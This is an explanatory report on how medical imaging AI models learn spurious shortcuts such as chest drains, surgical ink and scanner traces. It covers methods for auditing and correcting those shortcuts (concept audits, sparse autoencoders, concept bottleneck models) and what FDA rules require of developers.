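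The researchers found an unsuspected shortcut in OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the terms that raised its malignancy score were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small areas of bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched both terms showed blue and purple ink from surgical markings. When the researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of bare skin, the model became more likely to answer "malignant". For lighter skin, this happened only when the prompt contained no worked examples.

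Ink was already a known shortcut, but the same search produced less familiar candidates. The concepts "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the malignancy score, and the matching images showed faces and scalps. In follow-up tests, the model gave pictures of faces and scalps lower malignancy scores than pictures of plain skin, so it could miss cancers on the head.

When the researchers asked the model to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was one of the top concepts among about 10,000 words. The X-rays that best matched the word showed pacemaker wires, leads for recording the heartbeat and other support devices. Nobody had listed medical equipment as a suspected shortcut. The finding is plausible, but the researchers didn't report testing it by adding or removing wires, as they had added dots to the skin.

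### Finding groups without a word list

A list of words can't include a feature that has no common name, and a vision-language model may not recognise every feature that has one. Some methods therefore start with patterns in the audited model and name them later.

An early example, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a concept. It can find a shortcut only if the segments separate the shortcut from its surroundings. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE on their altered images, it isolated the hospital tag in 25% of cases and failed on the stripes and the blur.

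Reveal2Revise, a framework that Pahde and colleagues extended in 2025, looks for unusual behaviour instead. For each image, the software estimates how much every pixel or neuron contributed to the diagnosis. It then places images with similar patterns close together on a two-dimensional map. An isolated cluster may contain images that the model classifies for an unusual reason. The software can also map the neurons to find those the model uses differently from the rest.

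Pahde and colleagues tried this on photographs of moles, endoscopy images of the gut, chest X-rays and ECGs. Some of the shortcuts were natural, such as rulers and plasters next to moles, and the researchers had added others. In the melanoma model, grouping images by pixels revealed those with a black circular border, which is always in the same place. Images with rulers, which can lie anywhere, were scattered when grouped by pixels but came together when grouped by neurons.

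Once an auditor has found a few examples, the search becomes an ordinary concept audit. The auditor fits a CAV to them, ranks all the other images by how strongly their activations align with it, checks the top of the list by eye, and fits the CAV again. This process found images with rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. It also greatly reduces the work of building an audit set.

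This approach can miss common shortcuts, because a shortcut has to be unusual to stand out. Pahde and colleagues found that dominant shortcuts, such as a timestamp added to images of the gut, may not look like outliers. In the invented example at the start, 400 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. For a model that relies on drains, these 400 are the normal case and the 100 untreated patients are the outliers. An auditor who inspected only those 100 would see nothing suspicious in their X-rays, because the clue is the absence of a drain.

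Pahde and colleagues recommend also examining typical patterns, which another of their tools groups into prototypes. With the right tool, they could detect every shortcut they considered. But they knew which shortcuts the data contained, so they could tell when a tool had failed and try the next one. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't tell whether an empty result means the model is sound or the tool failed.

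### Starting from the model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use a model's errors to decide which patterns in its activations to examine. Their method needs a finished model and an audit set with diagnoses, but no labels for any suspected feature. It cuts images into patches and breaks down the model's activations into about ten recurring patterns per class. For each image the model got wrong, it then calculates the small change in activations that would most quickly correct the answer.

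Suppose a model relies on drains. When it misses an untreated collapsed lung, the quickest correction is to add the pattern for a drain. When it raises a false alarm about a healthy patient with a drain, the quickest correction is to remove that pattern. The method scores each pattern by how consistently this happens:

- *A* = share of missed cases with the pattern after the correction − share with it before
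- *R* = share of false alarms with the pattern before the correction − share with it after
- bias score = (*A* + *R*) / 2

Model A, which detects only drains, misses 100 patients without a drain and raises 25 false alarms about patients with one. If the correction added the drain pattern in 80 of the 100 missed cases and removed it in 20 of the 25 false alarms, both shares would be 0.8, and so would the score. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a warning.

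The method was tested on a standard set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images of water birds had a watery background. The patterns with high scores mostly showed backgrounds. Suppressing those patterns, without retraining the model, raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random patterns lowered it to 43.7%, so the improvement depended on which patterns were suppressed.

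The results were less clear for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. The method picked out patterns related to the shape and length of hair, which were only weakly linked to gender. Suppressing them still raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method may have found part of the shortcut, or a related one that nobody had labelled.

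Vitry and colleagues didn't test medical images, where one of their assumptions may not hold. They assume that a missed case usually shows the real signs of its class, so whatever the correction adds is probably spurious. This is reasonable for birds, whose shape is visible in every photograph. But a small collapsed lung may be so faint that the model barely detects it. The quickest correction could then be to strengthen the pattern for a collapsed lung, which would give a genuine sign of disease a high score.

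The method also needs enough errors to learn from. If almost every collapsed lung in the audit set has a drain, a model that relies on drains makes few mistakes there. An auditor would need to add X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, and would be more likely to do so if they already suspected that the model relied on drains.

### Thousands of features and a language model to read them

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Only a few features are active for any one image. Because each feature is rarely active, it often corresponds to one recognisable thing. The features have no names, so someone has to look at the images in which each one is most active to work out what it represents.

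Researchers have begun to apply these networks to medical models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied them to a radiology model that handles images and text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. A person can practically inspect ten features, but a feature that is useful and easy to name can still be a shortcut.

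Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, searched for shortcuts directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the output of a chest X-ray network and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays of collapsed lungs from other X-rays in the training set. They then asked a language model, which received no drain labels, to score how spurious each feature was from 0 to 10. It scored 38 features at 8 or higher and described them as chest drains, heart-monitor leads, text at the edge of the film, and the image's black border.

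In this extreme training set, all 576 patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and none of the other 576 did. An ordinary classifier trained on it was only 33.3% accurate in the group where it did worst. The researchers then penalised the classifier for relying on the features that the language model flagged. In several versions of the experiment, its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% that the same classifier reached when trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the flagged features included the ones that mattered.

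The search was partly guided, because the instructions told the language model to look for medical equipment, which includes drains, or for anything else that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung. Fel and colleagues then turned the flagged features into a penalty using 600 X-rays that they had already balanced by diagnosis and by drain, and they chose their settings on a validation set that also had drain labels. An auditor who didn't suspect drains would not have the balanced X-rays or the labels. The test set contained only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

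The 120 features also came from a comparison of sick and healthy patients, before any diagnostic classifier was involved. The search therefore identified only candidates, which were present in the network and linked to the diagnosis. The evidence that a classifier relied on any of them came from the later training experiment.

That second step can fail. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to decide how much weight each patch gets. They looked for heads that concentrated on a single patch, without using any list of concepts. One of the 144 heads stood out because, on 62% of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top left corner, which often contained printed text, more than twice the attention it gave the centre. When the researchers replaced the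 text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images.

Switching off this head, which looks like an unsuspected shortcut, changed a trained chest X-ray classifier's prediction for only 5% of images, and no more often for images with the corner problem than for the others (4.9% against 5.2%). Switching off three suspicious heads changed the prediction for 9.8% of images with the corner problem and 11.7% of the others.

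Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that ordinary tests can't detect the shortcut, and that removing a few heads leaves it intact because the network stores the text in many places. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the classifier detects the text but doesn't use it. The head was already present in a network trained on everyday photographs, where attention to high-contrast lettering has nothing to do with disease. Erasing the text from the X-rays and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help decide between these explanations.

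### Who decides what is spurious?

All these methods produce candidate shortcuts that someone with medical knowledge still has to judge. Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual pattern can be clinically valid but rare. A cluster with a bluish tint, which they found in their melanoma model, could reflect the camera or the pigment in the mole. They recommend that model developers and medical experts examine the candidates together. The Visual Concept Ranking paper likewise describes its method as a way to generate hypotheses, which people must interpret and test.

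The expert needs to see the images as well as the labels. Purpura, or bleeding under the skin, is a real medical finding, so a dermatologist who saw only the label might have accepted it as a reasonable feature for the model to detect. The images showed ink, which made the error obvious. A language model can sort thousands of features before the expert sees them, but it may make the same kind of plausible labeling error, and what it flags as spurious depends on its instructions.

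The expert will miss some shortcuts too. A radiologist comparing two groups of X-rays that differ in the patients' race or in scanner noise may see no difference, and ICON's unexplained share doesn't show what the difference is. The auditor can then compare the records attached to the images in each group, including the scanner, department, date and patient details. If almost all the images in one group came from a single machine, that machine is a possible source of the shortcut, even though nobody can see the difference in the images.

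## Does building a model on clinical concepts solve the problem?

A developer can build a model that has to compute its diagnosis from named clinical signs, instead of searching a finished model for shortcuts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a model of this kind. One part of the network scores each concept from the image, and another part computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The developer needs concept labels for the training images, but the finished model needs only the image.

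### A diagnosis from three scores

Suppose a model for collapsed lung uses three concepts: a visible lung edge, missing blood vessels beyond that edge, and a heart pushed to one side. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and training has produced this formula:

- total = 3 × lung edge + 2 × missing vessels + 1 × shifted heart − 3
- probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

For an X-ray with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 2.7 + 1.6 + 0.1 − 3 = 1.4, and the probability of a collapsed lung is 80%. A radiologist may notice that the supposed lung edge is a fold of skin. Changing the lung-edge score from 0.9 to 0 lowers the total to −1.3 and the probability to 21%.

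The formula has no term for a chest drain. If the developer had listed drains as a fourth concept and training had given them a large weight, anyone who read the formula would see the problem. They wouldn't have to fit a concept activation vector or choose a layer, as they would when auditing a finished model.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. Their models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. One version needed about a quarter of the training images to match the standard network. When the researchers replaced the model's scores for two concepts with radiologists' values, the error fell to about 0.3.

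Knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Many diagnoses have no such agreed list.

*Knee-xRAI* (2026), a newer system that also grades knees from named findings, shows that developers can directly check which findings affect the grade. Without the evidence on joint space, it correctly graded 0% of grade 4 knees, down from 88%. It should depend on joint space, since narrowing of the joint largely defines the higher grades. But its bone-spur detector was weak, with an average agreement with human labels of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a sensible grading formula can't correct for poor detection.

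Koh and colleagues tested the effect of changing backgrounds on photographs of birds, not on knee images. They pasted each species onto one type of scenery for training and another for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. A concept such as "black wing" belongs to many species, so in training it appeared against many backgrounds and wasn't strongly tied to any one of them. Still, the concept models had misclassified only 20% to 24% of birds in the original photographs. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily make a model more robust.

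### Concepts from medical literature

The most direct medical test comes from Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. Their model, KnoBo, gets its concepts from medical literature:

1. A language model reads passages from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and writes 150 questions, such as whether the X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung).
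2. Another language model reads the reports that accompany a separate collection of X-rays and answers each question. These answers serve as labels for training one detector per concept.
3. A linear formula combines the 150 scores into a diagnosis. During training, a penalty discourages weights whose sign contradicts medical knowledge.

The researchers built ten datasets with a planted link between the diagnosis and sex, age, race, hospital or a similar feature. In the dataset for sex, for example, all patients with the diagnosis were one sex in training and the other sex in the final test. Both classes were the same size, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy on the five X-ray datasets and on five others that the researchers split at random.

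| Model | Link as in training | Link reversed | Randomly split datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| Same concepts plus an unrestricted network | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| Network trained on the concept labels, without a bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% |

KnoBo's accuracy was seven points lower than the standard network's where the shortcut worked and almost 42 points higher where it misled. On skin images with the link reversed, KnoBo scored 70.5%, compared with 47.6% for the standard network. But on randomly split skin datasets it scored 78.1%, about six points below the standard network. Yang and colleagues attribute this lower score to a lack of good training data for the skin concepts.

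The bottleneck may explain only part of the improvement. On X-rays, the network trained on the same concept labels but without a bottleneck came within four points of KnoBo when the link was reversed. On skin images, the gap was about 11 points.

KnoBo also didn't eliminate the shortcuts. When the link to age was reversed, it was right for only 38.8% of X-rays, which is worse than guessing. Its 150 concepts didn't include the patient's age, so information about age must have reached the formula through the scores for clinical signs.

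### How a score can carry more than its name

A concept score is usually a decimal, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Researchers call this leakage. For example, a network might score a bone spur at 0.91 in a mildly arthritic knee and at 0.94 in a severely arthritic one. A doctor would read both as "bone spur present", but the formula can use the difference.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on the same knee X-rays by giving each model only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A model whose two parts were trained together had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so its single score must have contained far more information than the concept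 itself.

Training the two parts separately largely prevents this, because the detectors are then trained only to match the concept labels, not to predict the grade. Separately trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as with the true values. With all ten concepts, separate training raised the error only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores, where I(*A*; *B*) is the mutual information, or how much *A* reveals about *B*:

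- leakage about the diagnosis = I(predicted concept; diagnosis) − I(true concept; diagnosis)
- leakage between concepts = I(predicted concept 1; predicted concept 2) − I(true concept 1; true concept 2)

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one type of concept model (0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck), but only because that model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because the extra information could be a real sign of disease missing from the concept list.

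### Detectors that take shortcuts

Even without leakage from the diagnosis, a concept detector can learn a shortcut. If most X-rays with a visible lung edge also show a drain, the detector for "lung edge" may respond to the drain. In the invented model, a patient with a drain and a healthy lung might then score 0.8 for the edge, 0.7 for missing vessels and 0 for a shifted heart. The model would output a 69% probability of a collapsed lung, and its formula would still appear to rely only on signs of disease.

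High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the test images may contain the same spurious link, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Using heat maps, Margeloiu and colleagues found that a detector for a bird's wing pattern responded to the whole bird, even in a separately trained model, though they add that heat maps may be unsuited to this kind of model. An auditor could get stronger evidence by testing each detector as if it were a diagnostic model, for example by adding a chest drain to an image and checking whether the "lung edge" score changes.

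The risk is greater when software chooses the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a driving model whose learned concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a concept bottleneck that imitates an existing model, and warns that a faithful imitation may reproduce the original's shortcut instead of exposing it. So if a hospital builds a concept-based version of a product and all the concept names look sensible, the product may still rely on a shortcut.

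Deleting a bad concept from the formula may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can still carry its signal (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*). Their method uses the deleted concept's scores to find training images that break the pattern, such as collapsed lungs without drains, and gives those images more weight when it retrains the model. It also alters some of the images that fit the pattern. On standard test datasets with known shortcuts, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model.

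### What if the list is incomplete?

A strict bottleneck can't use any sign that is missing from its list. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on bird photographs, using a list of only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another model, which could also use 500 unnamed activations, identified 73.3%, and its accuracy still improved when a person corrected its concepts.

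Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. They can also train the model to give the right answer when every listed concept has its true value, so that the unnamed activations tend to supply only what the list lacks. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage could let in shortcuts but leaves the question open, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. That question is the main one for a hospital worried about shortcuts. When Yang and colleagues added an unrestricted network to KnoBo's concepts, accuracy with the link reversed fell to 30.6%, as the table shows.

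Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, try to let a model use unlisted signs but not shortcuts. Their example of an unlisted sign is a narrowed windpipe, which helps identify a flare-up of chronic lung disease but which most clinicians would leave off a list. As a simple case, suppose the severity of a disease is *C* + *U*, where *C* is a listed sign and *U* is an unlisted one that averages zero. In the training data, a shortcut *S* always equals *C*.

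- A standard model can't distinguish *C* from *S*, and may learn 0.5*C* + 0.5*S* + *U*.
- A strict bottleneck learns *C* and ignores *U*.
- A concept credible model first learns *C*, then trains a second network on the remaining error. That error is *U*, so *S* has nothing to add, and the result is *C* + *U*.

For a new patient with *C* = 2, *U* = 1 and no shortcut (*S* = 0), the true severity is 3. The standard model and the strict bottleneck both predict 2, and the concept credible model predicts 3.

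This version fails if the shortcut is linked to the unlisted sign, because the second network can then use either. Wang and colleagues therefore offer another version, EYE, that trains everything together but penalises weights on unlisted features more than weights on listed ones. They raise the penalty as far as possible without making the model significantly less accurate than a standard one on data that still contain the shortcut.

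They tested both versions on bird images, using image noise as the shortcut. Once they removed the noise, the two versions classified 75% to 76% of images correctly, compared with 73% for a strict bottleneck and 56% for a standard network. They also trained models to find fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays where the condition was linked to the patient's sex. EYE did better than the alternatives across the range of links they tested, but every method got worse as the link weakened and reversed.

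Both versions assume that the shortcut doesn't affect the listed concepts, and that it adds no information about the diagnosis once those concepts are known. Nobody can check either assumption without knowing the shortcut. The chest drain violates the second assumption whenever the lung is hard to read, because the drain still adds information. Training the model to preserve accuracy on the original data would then tend to keep it using the drain.

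### Concepts learned by a foundation model

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) learns 144 visual patterns instead of starting with a written list of concepts. It does this by training a layer, without concept labels, on top of an unchanged large network pretrained on everyday images. It then sorts the patterns into four to six scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. The model's score for each diagnosis is exactly the sum of the scales' contributions and a constant, so no shortcut can act outside them.

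In one experiment, a green dot was drawn on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and 5% of the other images. Accuracy fell by 25 points when the dot was moved to other diagnoses. One end of a single scale in the model accounted for 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and naming software labelled that end "a green dot". Removing the scale raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58.1% to 78.0%, still below the roughly 85% achieved by a model trained without the dot. When the dot was on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other images, removal raised accuracy by only about five points.

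In a chest X-ray model, one scale tracked whether the beam passed from front to back, as in bedside images of sicker patients, or from back to front. The model's AUC was 0.88 when the view agreed with the diagnosis and 0.66 when it didn't. Huang and colleagues identified this shortcut but didn't fix it, and they could find it only because the files recorded the view. The naming software might not identify an unrecorded shortcut, because it chooses from a fixed list of terms.

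The method performed nearly as well as the best specialised models. Its AUC on chest X-rays was 0.813, compared with 0.823 to 0.844 for those models, and it roughly matched them on skin images.

### Retraining to drop a known shortcut

A developer who already knows the shortcut can retrain an ordinary model to ignore it, without a list of clinical concepts. Müller and Berens compared ways of doing this on CheXpert chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose training images so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of cases.

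The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often. The others change what the network encodes. Adversarial training penalises the network whenever a second classifier can recover the patient's sex. Disentanglement splits the network's final activations into one part for the disease and another for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The researchers tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy as measures of dependence.

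| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease part | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
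| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |

Distance correlation with rebalancing did best overall, and mutual information did about as well but took far longer to train. Neither reduced accuracy on the original test set, where the AUC rose by 0.09. Only maximum mean discrepancy reduced accuracy there. But sex and diagnosis were much less closely linked in that test set than in training. The benchmark had no test set with the 95% link, where giving up a shortcut would reduce accuracy the most.

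Rebalancing alone gave almost the same AUC, even though a simple classifier could still predict sex correctly from the disease part two thirds of the time. The network still encoded sex but relied on it much less. Separating the two parts more completely helped more on retinal scans with artificial noise, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.98 for the combined method.

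All these methods need training images labeled for the shortcut, and rebalancing also needs some patients who don't fit the pattern. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once it can no longer use the first. A developer who has corrected for drains therefore still has to test the new model for heart-monitor leads, text and scanner traces.

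## What must developers show regulators today?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't require a concept audit or name a shortcut test that an imaging product must pass. They mostly ask how well the product performs and on which patients. Some US rules also call for results broken down by hospital, scanner or confounder, which can expose a shortcut if the developer reports on the feature involved.

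### Three routes to the US market

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. It sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). The class largely determines the route to market, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

| Route | Products that use it | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
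| 510(k) notification | Mostly class II products similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the older product in intended use, technology and performance |
| De Novo request | New types of product with low or moderate risk | That the rules for all devices, plus any special rules for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III products | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

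By law, a new type of device starts in class III whatever its risk, and a successful De Novo request moves it to a lower class. Other companies can then use the quicker 510(k) route, in which they compare their products with the first one.

In capsule endoscopy, for example, the patient swallows a pill-sized camera, and software searches the video for abnormal areas in the small bowel. NaviCam ProScan, made by the Chinese company Ankon, received De Novo authorisation in December 2023. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a later product of the same type, Deep Capsule, which the agency cleared in March 2026.

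By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k) and many of them in radiology. The agency has also moved radiology software for detection and diagnosis from class III to class II, according to Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*.

Equivalence is a weak safeguard against shortcuts. Suppose two products both detect collapsed lung by relying on visible chest drains, and both are tested on archives in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. The newer product will look about as sensitive as the older one.

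### Which rules are binding?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires every device manufacturer to follow general controls, such as reporting harmful incidents and running a quality system. For most class II products, the FDA adds special controls, which are regulations for a single type of device. A product that doesn't meet them can't stay in class II. The FDA also publishes guidance, which describes its current thinking but isn't binding, so "should" in guidance means that something is recommended.

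The FDA published a final order on capsule endoscopy software on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The order adds to the federal regulations a classification that had applied since the FDA authorised ProScan. The agency's summary of that decision, *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, sets out the special controls. Test images "must be from sites that are different from sites used in training" or development. The developer must also report results for each study site, relevant demographic group and system that acquires the images.

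The FDA's June 2026 order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, covers radiology software that takes measurements from images and that its maker plans to update. The first product of this type estimates how much of the heart's blood leaves with each beat. The two sets of terms differ in ways that matter for shortcuts.

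| | Capsule endoscopy software | Radiology measurement software |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | From sites that supplied no training or development data | Independent of the training and development data |
| Results for separate groups | By study site, demographic group and acquisition system | For important groups, such as those that differ in confounders, other diseases or image acquisition, with enough cases to estimate performance in each |
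| Information for users | Test methods, results and subgroup analyses | The same kind of summary, with cases broken down by relevant confounders, and a description of situations in which the product may fail |
| After authorisation | Further clinical data, unless the FDA decides they are unnecessary | A record of planned changes and how the developer will test them |

The capsule terms are stricter about where the test images come from. The radiology terms require only independence, and a developer could argue that different patients from the same hospital are independent. But the radiology terms explicitly mention "clinically relevant confounders", which is the closest either set comes to requiring a test for shortcuts.

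The order doesn't list those confounders, so the developer and the FDA's reviewers have to work out which ones matter. Suppose the FDA applied the same terms to model A, the invented model that detects only chest drains. If the developer listed drains as a confounder, the results would show that the model catches every collapsed lung with a drain and none without. If nobody thought of drains, the developer could meet the requirement with results by age, scanner and other lung diseases. The rule therefore works for known shortcuts, but it relies on the developer and reviewers to think of them.

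### The evidence behind one product

The ProScan summary describes in unusual detail what the FDA has accepted. Ankon collected videos from 2,642 patients at eight institutions in China. It trained the lesion detector on videos from 1,476 of these patients and tested it on videos from another 218. The test patients were new to the detector but came from the same collection as the training patients.

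The software flagged 127 of 129 patients with an abnormal bowel, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 56 of 89 patients with a normal bowel, so its specificity was 37%. Its specificity for single images was 97.5%, but one marked image is enough to flag a patient, and each video contains many images. The FDA's summary reports no major differences by sex, age or type of lesion, but it gives no separate results for the eight institutions.

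The external evidence came from a study of 133 patients at seven European hospitals that had supplied no training data. Doctors using the software identified 98 of the 105 patients with significant disease, compared with 83 for doctors reading the videos unaided. With the software, the average reading time fell from almost 34 minutes to under 4.

However, the researchers didn't record how the software performed on its own in Europe. Doctors rejected every false alarm, so the results omit an unknown number of its mistakes. If the software had learned to pick up traces of the Chinese hospitals' equipment or procedures, the study might not have revealed it. The researchers also didn't record the European patients' race or ethnicity, and all the patients in the Chinese tests were Asian.

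The FDA acknowledged these gaps, writing that it could not exclude unaddressed variables linked to the differences between the two populations. It required Ankon to run a further study after authorisation, which must also measure the software's output before a doctor reviews it. The agency judged that the benefits outweighed the risks until then, partly because doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. A hospital that bought ProScan based on the original evidence would know that the software helped experienced readers in Europe, but not which features it used.

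### What other products disclose

Public evidence for most products is thinner. The reviews described earlier found that developers of commercial radiology software rarely publish results by age, sex or race, and that many FDA summaries omit basic study details.

Those reviews cover only what outsiders can read. A developer may have given the FDA subgroup results that the public summary omits, so their absence doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests. But hospitals can't use unpublished results. If a public summary doesn't identify the test sites, nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether a high score came from new hospitals or from the ones that supplied the training data.

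### Confounders in the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA discusses shortcuts most directly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a nonbinding draft guidance on what developers should include in an application. The agency doesn't use the word "shortcut", but it warns that a model can learn features of particular scanners, patient groups or hospitals that have little to do with disease. Its examples include training data in which all the diseased patients were scanned on the same machine, and melanoma photographs that contain a ruler. A model that learns such a confounder can make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics".

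The FDA also recognises that a test can miss the problem if its data contain the same confounders as the training data. The draft therefore makes several recommendations about the test:

- The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the model's developers should have no access to them.
- Data from a single site are generally not enough. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
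- The developer should plan subgroup analyses before the study. These should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounders.
- Where the risk justifies it, the developer should test how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in the images and in how people use it.

A developer who followed all of this would probably catch a model that identifies hospitals by their metal tokens. A model that relies on chest drains is harder to catch, because three US hospitals may all treat collapsed lungs the same way. The draft asks for a larger share of US patients than other devices might need, since medical practice and populations differ abroad. That makes sense for estimating how a product will perform in the United States, but data from a foreign hospital that treats patients differently might better expose a shortcut.

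Subgroup results may also be imprecise. The FDA asks for statistically adequate numbers of patients in a subgroup only when a developer makes a specific claim about that group's results. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A study with small subgroups could easily miss a moderate shortcut.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before making a diagnosis. It compares two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs will seem more accurate if some of the rejected ones were simply hard to diagnose. The agency recommends checking how many images the software discards and recalculating its performance with every discarded image counted as a wrong diagnosis. The same check would matter for a shortcut if the software tended to reject images of patients for whom the shortcut fails.

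The draft does not recommend inspecting a model's activations for concepts or editing suspected features in and out of images. It does discuss tools that explain a model's output to users. These tools can increase confidence in a model, but badly designed ones can "significantly mislead users", so the FDA wants developers to validate them. This advice concerns what doctors see on the screen, but it would be sensible to hold concept audits to the same standard because linear probes and concept vectors can easily give false results.

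The agency adds that telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in some patient groups, may not be enough to control it. A label warning that a product works poorly in patients without drains might therefore not satisfy a reviewer.

This guidance was still a draft when the FDA set its priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, the agency's second tier of priorities. It is now on the A-list (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), which means the agency aims to finish it by the end of September 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, except where it cites a law or regulation that already applies.

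### Updates after authorisation

A model that passed its tests can acquire a new shortcut when its developer retrains it. Developers normally need new permission for a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has let them make changes without a new application if they described those changes in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA agreed to in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance for AI products, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Developers can include the plan in a 510(k), De Novo or PMA application. How well the plan protects against shortcuts depends on its tests. If it requires only that the AUC not fall, retraining on a hospital's own data could strengthen a shortcut and still meet the plan's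 conditions. Repeating the subgroup tests after each update would offer more protection.

Some radiology products might avoid premarket review. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) notification had been under consideration. Around mid-September, the FDA's *CDRH New* page listed a Federal Register item about such exemptions for software that detects or diagnoses disease on scans and software that moves urgent cases up the queue. An exempt product would still have to meet its special controls, but the FDA would not check the test results before the product went on sale.

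Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure that performance.

### The consultation on generative AI

Generative models, which write text or create images, fit these rules less easily. A product that drafts a radiology report has no single score from which to calculate an AUC. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device as of June 2026, although in March it had given one patient-facing product a "breakthrough" designation.

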